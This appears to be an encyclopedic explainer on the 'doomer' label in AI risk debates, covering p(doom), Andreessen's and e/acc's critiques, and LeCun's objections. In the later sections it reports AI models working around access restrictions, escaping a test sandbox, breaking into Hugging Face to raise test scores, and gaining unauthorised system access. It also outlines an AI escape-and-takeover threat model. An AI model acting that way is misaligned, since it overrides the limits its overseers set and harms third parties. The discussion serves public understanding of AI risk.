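# The "doomer" label in the debate over AI risk

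## What does "doomer" mean, and who is called one?

"Doomer" is a usually pejorative label for someone who warns that artificial intelligence may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Doomerism" is the outlook that critics attribute to such people. The word spread through the AI debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly among people who thought the warnings were wrong or harmful. By September 2026, news organisations were using it as a plain heading. Many people called doomers prefer to call themselves AI safety advocates, people who argue for research, rules or restraint to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

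The catastrophe they have in mind is human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, and the risk of this is called existential risk (x-risk). The argument is roughly that companies are trying to build "superintelligence", a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, that nobody yet knows how to give such a machine goals people could live with, and that a machine with other goals might push humanity aside while pursuing them. People differ in how convincing they find these steps, and they compare their views using p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

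In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed his figure alongside others: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These are degrees of belief, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. They are also hard to compare. Hubinger's estimate has a ten-year deadline. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that "doom" may or may not include a future in which humans survive without power, so two people can appear to disagree when they are estimating different events. Estimates also depend on what a person assumes others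 will do. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill us with probability 80%, and that governments have an even chance of preventing anyone from building it, could honestly answer 80% if they assume it is built, or 40% if they account for the chance that it isn't.

### From peak oil to AI

The word "doomer" predates the debate over AI. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about peak oil, whose members expected society to collapse once oil extraction failed. Some members openly called themselves doomers. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian, ran a website that advised readers to eat lower on the food chain, alter their houses and consider not having children. Not all doomers despaired. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for fellow doomers, told them to keep a positive attitude.

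The word became a term of derision later, through cartoons. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan were drawing variants of a stock character called Wojak to mock different groups online, with names that rhymed with "boomer". The Doomer, who appeared that September, was a man in his twenties who had stopped trying, usually drawn with a dark beanie and a cigarette. A year later, the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay introduced the word to readers who had never seen the cartoon. In the climate debate, it came to mean someone who thinks it is too late to avert catastrophe. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that such doom-saying leads to the same inaction as denial.

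Climate campaigners who wanted more done used "doomer" against people who had given up. In the AI debate, the people who use it mostly want less done or think the danger is imaginary, and they use it against people who want more done. Hardly any of the people they call doomers have given up, but the word still suggests resignation, so a newcomer could easily take an "AI doomer" for a fatalist.

### One name, several views

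AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, distinguishes the beliefs that can get someone called a doomer. The mildest is that AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies believe this, and a number of them signed a public statement about the risk, issued in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. A stronger belief is that extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to avoid. The best-known person who believes this is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Fatalism about AI, the belief that extinction is inevitable and effort pointless, is uncommon.

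People who hold these beliefs often also want governments to pause or ban the development of advanced AI. That is a policy, and no estimate of the danger can settle whether governments should adopt it. Some people use "doomer" even more broadly, for anyone who thinks AI will put artists out of work, or even for anyone who thinks AI will never amount to much.

Suppose an engineer puts her p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 5%. She wants a law that makes developers test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release, but is otherwise happy for them to continue. A campaigner has a p(doom) of 90% and wants an international ban on building anything smarter than people. The engineer would side with the companies in a vote on that ban. Yet both are doomers in ordinary usage, because both worry about extinction and want rules. A critic who objects that "doomers want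 to outlaw AI" is therefore responding to the campaigner's proposal but not to the engineer's.

People's estimates of the risk don't determine which policies they support. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might favour a ban for that reason alone, since with about eight billion people alive, that amounts to about 400 million expected deaths. A campaigner who puts it at 90% might think a ban unattainable and work on technical research instead. Their positions also depend on how much they expect to gain from AI and whether they trust governments to restrain it.

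Rob Bensinger has proposed replacing the word with separate terms for how likely people think doom is and for whether and when they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do whatever people can. According to AISafety.info, his probability scale runs from "AGI risk fractionalists" (a p(doom) under 2%) through "AGI-wary" (about 2% to 20%) and "AGI-alarmed" (about 20% to 80%) to "AGI-grim" (above 80%). On this scale the engineer is wary and the campaigner is grim. Amodei, at 25%, would be alarmed, even though he runs one of the companies concerned. None of these names has caught on.

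### The quarrel over the word

This group has long had trouble with names. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile essay, Landau-Taylor (2025) recounts how the group first spoke of "AI safety", until people with smaller worries, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, took up the phrase. The group moved to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which was hard to misunderstand, but almost nobody adopted it. Opponents then supplied "AI Doomers". Landau-Taylor says that many of the people given this label find it somewhat offensive, and that some use it themselves for lack of a better one. He uses it throughout the essay, though he regrets its rudeness.

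His story of a stolen name has a counterpoint in *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), which notes that using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety issue for the people it misidentifies.

Within the AI safety community, the main objection to "doomer", which members were raising by 2023, is that identifying with the label makes it harder to change one's mind. Someone who thinks the evidence points to a high risk can revise that view when the evidence changes, but doing so is socially harder if she calls herself a doomer and has doomer friends. The label also makes it easier for outsiders to dismiss the person instead of addressing the argument. People also disagree about what the word means. One member of the community had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) of about 80%, then asked a few people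 at a party. Some counted anyone who thought the problem worth worrying about, even at 5%, while others meant a particular set of researchers around MIRI. This was a small, informal sample, but it suggests that even insiders use the word differently.

Defenders of the word say that every label for a group is crude, and that social media would make the debate tribal whatever anyone called anyone. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, have used it among themselves without meaning it as an insult. One critic of the movement argued that people who spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme must expect others to call them something, and that if they cannot agree on a name they will get one they dislike. Another wanted a term for the combination of a high p(doom) with the beliefs that AI will become dangerous before it has changed much else and that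 powerful systems will be highly rational agents.

That last defence seems the strongest because it gives the word a definite meaning. It also excludes most of the people now called doomers, including Hinton if 10% to 20% is too low to count. "AI pessimist", the replacement most often suggested, is too broad, since it would include Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, two prominent critics of the AI industry who are pessimistic about AI but scornful of talk about extinction. "MIRI-style pessimist" is more precise, and both sides of that exchange liked it, but it would mean little to someone new to the debate.

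Many people who are called doomers avoid the word. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews for *MIT Technology Review* with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, uses it freely but notes that many of those it describes prefer "advocates for AI safety". Several interviewees were keener to correct the beliefs associated with the name. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", although critics mock doomers for predicting that AGI is just around the corner. Others use the word in jest or to reclaim it. *Stop talking about p(doom)* puts some of the blame on the worried side's own jargon, arguing that p(doom) has become a badge of membership and so invites insults that are quicker to make than to answer.

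### Critics of the industry who use it too

Some people who complain about doomers are not optimists about technology. In 2023, some people who had spent years working on the present harms of AI argued that talk of extinction was a decoy. They said that when a company warns its product might end the world, the product sounds powerful, which helps the company attract investors and recruits. The warning also lets the company steer legislators towards a hypothetical machine and away from low pay, stolen data and privacy. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reports a version of this argument from Whittaker, the head of the messaging service Signal. She ties the doomer narrative to the business of surveillance and contrasts the harm AI does to marginalised people now with the harm that powerful people imagine for themselves later.

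Bristow and colleagues collect these arguments and add that heavy regulation can lock in the advantages of large companies, and that academics may serve corporate interests unintentionally. They support this largely with journalism and commentary. The argument reasonably explains who gains from the warnings, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, because a true warning can also be profitable. Some critics went further and alleged that the companies raise the alarm on purpose. That fits poorly with the history, since Yudkowsky was making his case long before companies had chatbots to sell.

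The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the same complaint without alleging bad faith. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who said on television that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus accepts that people inside the companies believe this, and he thinks AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. But he argues that no one has explained how a superintelligent machine with a motive would go on to kill every last person, and that a decade of "Doomer" talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

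Landau-Taylor's account supports the claim that early warnings helped to start the race. In that account, Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became the laboratory's first investor, and the same circle's ideas inspired the founders of OpenAI. Marcus's larger claim, that venture capitalists put in billions more each time someone predicts the end, is harder to support because investors also had working products to look at, and he offers no way to separate the two influences.

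### How the press sorts the camps

In the spring of 2023, a newspaper guide to AI's factions, reprinted as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, described the camp worried about extinction under the heading "AI Safety". On September 15, 2026, the news agency AFP published a similar guide, which ran as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) and used the heading "The doomers". Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) appeared the same day. These few headlines are weak evidence of a change in usage, since Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* had already set "doomers" against accelerationists when it explained the boardroom fight in which OpenAI's directors briefly removed Sam Altman, its chief executive, in late 2023.

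AFP's list of doomers includes Amodei, who trains some of the most advanced AI systems, and Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to train them. It also includes the computer scientists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. AFP contrasts them with the accelerationists, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and mentions in the same camp Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who considers the warnings overblown. It places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle. Marcus and Whittaker, who distrust both the companies and the predictions, fit none of these groups.

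Other schemes do include them. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the field into Doomers, Realists and Boosters, and says that on almost every important question two of these groups side against the third. Doomers and Realists agree that AI poses serious risks which Boosters play down. Realists and Boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now. Doomers and Boosters agree that AI is advancing extremely fast and that Realists refuse to see it. This explains why Marcus can sound like an accelerationist in one paragraph and a campaigner for regulation in the next. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, counts four camps, with Accelerationists and Cheerleaders as separate groups and the author among the Skeptics. Justen first presented the map in *A guide to the AI tribes* as a talk to incoming AI journalists, so some reporters presumably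 learn these categories before they have met any of the people in them.

Bristow and colleagues doubt that any small number of camps can describe people's views. They examine a different division, between researchers on present harms and researchers on uncontrollable AI, but most of their reasoning applies here too. People disagree about whether recent systems are a real step change, whether openly released models are dangerous, whether AI companies hold too much power, and whether anyone can steer the technology at all, and a person's answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict their answers to the others. Political scientists call squeezing such mixed opinions into opposed groups "ideological sorting" and regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict. Among other remedies, Bristow and colleagues suggest that more people act as what they call a surprising validator,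 someone who says openly when the other side is right. Marcus did this in a September 2026 essay, where he rejected Coxon's prediction but defended him against false stories about his career.

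## What case do Andreessen and the effective accelerationists make against "doomers"?

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In June 2023, when warnings of extinction were suddenly getting wide coverage, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website. He wrote it as a techno-optimist, someone who believes that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that governments should rarely restrain it. Some of his arguments concern the risk and others the people who warn of it, though he writes that impugning motives isn't enough and that the warnings deserve an answer on their merits.

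### Is there anything to fear?

Andreessen argues that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, that AI can make everyone's intelligence go further, and that developing it is therefore a moral obligation. He explains the fear of AI as a moral panic, a contagious and irrational alarm like those that greeted electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He grants that some technologies did turn out badly and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but he objects that panic inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

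That history is a reason to be suspicious of any new alarm, but not a strong one. Lists of silly panics leave out the alarms that were right, such as those over asbestos and leaded petrol. They also couldn't include a correct alarm about human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in TIME that March that people normally learn from a failed first attempt, but nobody would be left to try again after a fatal failure with AI.

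Andreessen calls the idea of killer AI a "profound category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to do so over billions of years, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI isn't alive and won't come to life any more than a toaster will, so it has no goals or desires.

This argument assumes that only living things can pursue goals, and recent AI systems are evidence against it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from tests and everyday work in which the company's model, Claude, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get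 past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Explaining the trick with the links doesn't require believing that Claude is alive. The model had a task, a limit blocked it, and it found another route. When AI safety researchers say a system has a goal, they generally mean only that it picks actions that bring some outcome closer, and picks different ones when something blocks it. A chess program protects its king without caring about it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed both its own operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

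So a machine can work against a restriction without being alive. Andreessen's conclusion could still be right. The October cases had minimal real-world impact, someone had given the models their tasks, and the cases don't show that a more capable system would turn on humanity. He could call Claude a faulty tool and expect its owners to repair it.

A more careful version of his argument drops the claim about goals. In this version, people seek dominance because natural selection favoured those who did, so a machine that never evolved would have no such drive. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a study of how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast reason about AI risk, found that five guests made this argument. Twelve argued instead that a system pursuing almost any objective will benefit from staying switched on and controlling more resources, so it may come to compete with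 people even if it has no evolved drive for power.

### What would count as evidence?

Andreessen also argues that the warnings about AI risk are unscientific. He asks what hypothesis anyone could test, what would falsify it, and how we would know we were entering a danger zone. He says the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!", which could be said of any invention. One can take this argument further than he does. If someone treats a model's bad behaviour as confirmation of the danger and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something, no observation could change that person's mind, and a ban that might deprive the world of new medicines needs better support.

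AI safety advocates reply that nobody can test extinction itself, but people can test the steps that might lead to it. Truong and colleagues compared Andreessen's reasoning with Yudkowsky's and found that their root disagreement is about whether such tests exist. In Yudkowsky's account, companies train AI on internet-connected computers. A system that understood its surroundings and could find security flaws would use them to escape, since asking a person for help is slow and might alert someone. It could then improve itself on less closely watched computers until it was able to kill everyone.

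The early steps of that story can be tested. If models had reliably stayed within their limits as they grew more capable, that would have counted against Yudkowsky. The incidents of 2026 count modestly in his favour. The last step remains untested, and a person can reasonably doubt it while accepting the early ones. Andreessen's own forecasts are no easier to falsify. He writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", and does not say what would change his mind.

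Andreessen's question about how we would know we were entering a danger zone was a good one, and companies have since tried to answer it. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter precautions for models with more dangerous abilities. But the company itself chose the thresholds that trigger those precautions.

### Baptists and Bootleggers

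Andreessen casts sincere AI safety advocates as "Baptists" and the people who stand to gain from rules that keep new competitors out as "Bootleggers." The terms come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who used them for a pattern in which sincere reformers give cover to people who gain from the reform. When the United States prohibited alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, and bootleggers profited because it closed their legal competitors.

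Marc Andreessen argues on the a16z website that the "Bootleggers", who support regulation because they profit from it, usually win. The result is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own benefit. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but, he says, left them much larger. Mergers during the 2008 crisis also enlarged those banks, so the law isn't the only possible cause.

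The capture argument is strongest when it assumes that no one is acting in bad faith. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is the same whatever a company's size. If that cost is $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue will hardly notice, while a start-up with ten employees may close. A law that everyone supports for good reasons could therefore leave a few firms in control of AI. Safety advocates have reason to worry about this too. Seven of the podcast guests who were pessimistic about extinction feared that a few companies or states would use powerful AI to control everyone else.

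The safety side's main reply is that legislators can exempt small companies. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, which makes it less likely that large companies wanted such rules for protection. Companies can also capture a government by persuading it to make no rules at all. Andreessen says that Bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", so his argument is a useful warning to anyone drafting a law but doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

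### Why he questions their motives

Andreessen says he would not normally question the motives of sincere people. He makes an exception because he finds this group's position unscientific and extreme, and because it is "already calling for physical violence". He describes demands that range from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war.

The description matches Yudkowsky's *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most powerful models, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such runs. Andreessen is right about the airstrikes and half right about nuclear war, which Yudkowsky was prepared to risk but did not propose to start.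 Elsewhere in his essay, Andreessen lists "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI", which Yudkowsky did not ask for. Yudkowsky had in mind governments using force to enforce an agreement.

The proposal also alarmed people much closer to Yudkowsky, and it is a poor guide to what doomers in general want. On a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and that funds much AI safety work, one commenter read *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* as a call for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, and urged others to reject that way of thinking.

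One of Andreessen's three explanations for why people issue the warnings is vanity. He recalls John von Neumann's jibe that Robert Oppenheimer confessed guilt over the atomic bomb to claim credit for it, and suggests that people who build AI while calling it terrible are doing the same. Some may be, but others may build it because they expect someone less careful to do so otherwise. The explanation also doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who doesn't build AI systems. Oppenheimer is an awkward example too, because the bombs worked regardless of why he expressed guilt.

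Andreessen also points to money, writing that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that listeners should treat their statements accordingly. A salary is a fair reason to check a claim, although many people take such jobs because they are already worried. The same scrutiny applies to Andreessen, who ends the a16z essay by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI builders as they can. The firm has since put a great deal of money into politics. Truong and colleagues found that, among the podcast's guests, the odds of an optimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about 50% higher for industry leaders than for academics. Financial interest might explain that, or optimists might be more likely to start companies.

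Andreessen's last explanation is that concern about AI risk has become a cult, and Yann LeCun makes the same comparison. Andreessen quotes Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, and inserts AI equivalents in brackets. The description fits only loosely, because millenarians expect the faithful to enter a purified world, for which Andreessen substitutes AI bans and the satisfaction of being proved right.

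Andreessen's own allies fit the template about as well. The founders of effective accelerationism write of "having faith" in a process that leads to a "technocapital singularity", and Andreessen's later manifesto lists patron saints. One sympathetic reader who shared the manifesto asked whether the ideology was turning into a religion. Still, the charge has some merit. Some AI safety advocates worry that having doomer friends makes it harder to change one's mind, and agreement among people who share friends and funders is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. These ties could help explain why people held a mistaken belief, but they don't show that the belief is mistaken.

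### Who else becomes a doomer

Andreessen discusses five risks, including extinction, and he also uses "doomer" for people who worry about some of the other four. He calls someone concerned about hate speech and misinformation from AI "this kind of doomer", and people who expect mass unemployment "automation-kills-jobs doomers".

Andreessen replies to the first group that once anyone builds a system for restricting the worst speech, governments and activists will keep demanding more restrictions. He tells the second that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed. He argues that machines make workers more productive, which lowers prices, and people spend what they save on other things, which creates new jobs. Both replies could be correct without changing the likelihood of extinction. But because "doomer" covers all these people, a reader convinced by the economics may think Andreessen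 has answered doomers in general.

Andreessen accepts one of the five risks, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do terrible things, including building bioweapons. He would rely on existing criminal law and on AI as a defence, and he thinks the greatest danger is that China wins the AI race. He argues that a ban would require a world government that monitored every computer. This is a serious objection to banning AI software, but a weaker one to limiting the largest training runs, because they need big installations of specialised chips, which are easier to find than code.

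### The physics of e/acc

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022 and favours developing AI as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". In July 2022 the founders published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

The effective accelerationists borrow a hypothesis from the physicist Jeremy England that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy. In their account, life does this by replicating, and intelligence does it better by spotting patterns that lead to resources. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made of many people, and they call capitalism a form of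 intelligence because it directs resources to the organisms that are useful to civilisation.

The founders of effective accelerationism base their trust in markets on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If half of an economy grows at 1% a year and the other half at 5%, average growth starts at 3% and rises by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year, because the faster half becomes a larger share of the economy. If a regulator makes both halves grow at 3%, the variance is zero and the average stays at 3%. The founders add that no regulator could know enough to steer a system as complex as an economy, so governments should let people discover through markets what a new technology is good for.

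The founders of effective accelerationism therefore think delay does harm. They expect a society that tries to stay as it is to lose to societies that adapt, and to forgo the energy beyond the solar system. They write of "deceleration" and "AGI alarmists". Their followers shortened "deceleration" to "decel", an insult for anyone who wants AI development slowed.

Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen, not whether we should want it. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. If acceleration is inevitable, it is also unclear why it needs a movement or how decels could do much harm. If people can choose whether to accelerate, someone has to argue that they should.

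Applied to Fisher's theorem, the argument that variety helps a population holds only if the population can survive losing some of its members. Entrepreneurs can learn from a thousand failed companies, but no one would be left to learn from an experiment that killed everyone. Accelerationists and "doomers" disagree about whether AI could be such an experiment.

The premises of effective accelerationism's founders are also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's. He says AI is safe because it did not evolve and does not compete. The founders expect competition to favour higher forms of intelligence, have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and think intelligence must leave the human body to reach the stars. One pessimist in the podcast study started from much the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion, that selection among artificial minds would favour the aggressive ones and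 end the human era.

### Delay as murder

Andreessen took up part of this doctrine four months after his essay, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The manifesto lists Beff Jezos and another e/acc writer, Bayeslord, among his patron saints and praises a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever. Andreessen left out e/acc's indifference to biology and insisted that the machine serves people. He also treated delay as a crime rather than an inefficiency, writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

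In the same text, Andreessen listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign". He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. But his claim that deaths caused by slowing AI are a form of murder implies that whoever slowed it would be a murderer.

Andreessen's argument is partly sound. If AI will cure diseases, people will die while they wait for it, and anyone who proposes a pause should count those deaths. But with about eight billion people alive, a year's delay that led to 100,000 deaths would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000. If it led to ten million deaths, the threshold would be one in 800. A delay might also fail to improve safety, or reduce it by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Andreessen can treat delay as pure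 loss only because he has already ruled out extinction. Someone who hasn't ruled it out could use the same reasoning to call the accelerationists murderers.

### How common are arguments about motive?

Charges of greed and cultishness are prominent in Andreessen's essay, but critics of the extinction argument seldom relied on them in long interviews. Truong and colleagues used several language models to break down what guests said in more than 400 episodes of the podcast. In a September 2026 revision, they sorted 101 lines of argument for optimism about extinction risk. Guests argued in ten of these that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, in eight that the danger comes from human misuse, and in six that AI lacks evolved drives. They compared talk of doom to a new religion in one, and in another attributed it to status anxiety among male scientists who are used to being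 the cleverest person present. In two more, they traced the fear to a century of robot fiction.

In total, four of the 101 explain the belief instead of disputing it. When the researchers paired optimists with pessimists, they traced about 40% of the root disagreements to beliefs about causes, 26% to forecasts and 11% to value judgements. These figures may understate the hostility. The models worked from summaries that kept each guest's views on AI but left out digressions, so the summaries could have omitted passing insults. A three-hour conversation also gives people more room for argument than a social media post does.

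## Why does Yann LeCun call warnings of extinction fear-mongering?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could end humanity. LeCun thinks they misunderstand the machines. He also thinks the warnings do damage by helping a few large companies shut out competitors and by driving people to despair. These claims need to be checked separately, because showing that a warning is false doesn't show that it does harm, or vice versa.

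### Orangutans and jet engines

In June 2023 LeCun told reporters in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he expected that to take many years, as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). He said that an AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and added, "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

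He made the case at greater length in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year. He made the familiar point that people's drive to dominate is a product of evolution, and added that only social species with hierarchies have it. Orangutans, he argued, are clever but don't live in groups, so they have no such desire, and a machine needn't have one either. He also thought that language models, the systems behind chatbots, were an "off-ramp" from the road to real intelligence, and that making them bigger would never bring them to human level. LeCun thought Hinton was frightened because he overrated these models.

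LeCun also expected engineers to make AI safe, as they had done with turbojets. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one, yet engineers eventually made them extremely reliable. His plan for AI was to hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce any output that violated them, which he compared to writing laws for people.

The orangutans are a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone produces ambition. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on that claim, and neither do the arguments of the podcast guests who expect almost any objective to give a system reason to stay switched on. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton says that AI systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He warns that an AI "may derive subgoals" that make it want to get rid of people, even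 if no one involved has bad intentions.

Hard-wired objectives might prevent this. But people can obey a law's wording while defeating its purpose, so LeCun's comparison with laws is less reassuring than he intends. He also admitted that engineers had not begun to solve the problem, since nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. His guardrails would therefore protect people from a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet, but not from the language models that companies already run.

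LeCun's jet comparison has a gap too. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind modern air safety killed thousands of passengers. The comparison works if AI accidents also stay small enough to learn from, which is the point in dispute.

### Whom do the warnings help?

In a post on October 29, 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He told Hinton and Bengio, among others, that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Developers of open models publish them for anyone to download, run and alter. If regulators ended this, he argued, a few companies in the United States and China would control everyone's "entire digital diet". The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak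 AI future* reports that this prospect kept him up at night.

LeCun's accusation is close to Andreessen's story of Baptists and Bootleggers, except that LeCun names people. His worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but people can also have an honest reason to restrict open models, because a developer who publishes a dangerous one can't take it back.

LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest. It was giving away its Llama models, and The Decoder suggested that it might want them to become a standard platform, like Google's Android for phones, and then earn money from services built on top. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying for rules that suited them, but were divided over openness. LeCun conceded to TIME that working at Meta influenced his opinion "to some extent". The Decoder's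 writer thought he was probably sincere, since he could have worked almost anywhere and may have started Meta's open-model strategy himself.

Marcus and others have made the related charge that talk of extinction brings in investment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this and found none. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT's success led to both the investment and the worry. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they have a stake in the debate too.

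### Do the warnings cause despair?

While he was still at Meta, LeCun began calling the people who issue the warnings "apocalyptic cults". The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that he was reacting to messages shared from an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. In the messages, members described months of grief and trouble sleeping and eating. LeCun concluded that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". In the same exchange, he complained that a small number of radicals had rich donors and a great deal of influence over regulators, which seems inconsistent with his claim that pessimists give up.

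François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, added that he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected AI to kill them. He heard from others who had stopped because they expected AI to make everyone rich.

In May 2026 LeCun made a more specific claim, telling Axios in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* that a small proportion of high school students were "actually kind of depressed" because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He offered no figures. Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* that no research was available to show how warnings about jobs affect these students. The nearest evidence Angelo found was a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said AI's development made them anxious or angry, up from 22% a year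 before. But anxiety and anger aren't depression, and Angelo linked the mood mainly to fears about entry-level work.

Some adults who work on AI appear to be distressed. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. These people know far more about AI than most teenagers do, and their work may upset them more than anything they read.

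In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, shares LeCun's concern. He says the dominance of such talk is "very, very harmful", including for young people, but like LeCun he gives no evidence. It is quite plausible that some teenagers take predictions of extinction to heart. A study could show how many by following the same pupils over time and asking them separately about jobs, extinction and mood. A high number would be a reason to word the warnings carefully, but it would have no bearing on whether they are true.

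### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped the environment meant to contain them during a test of their hacking abilities. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained information that raised their test scores. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

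LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and other recent incidents. He said the models were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test software, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable".

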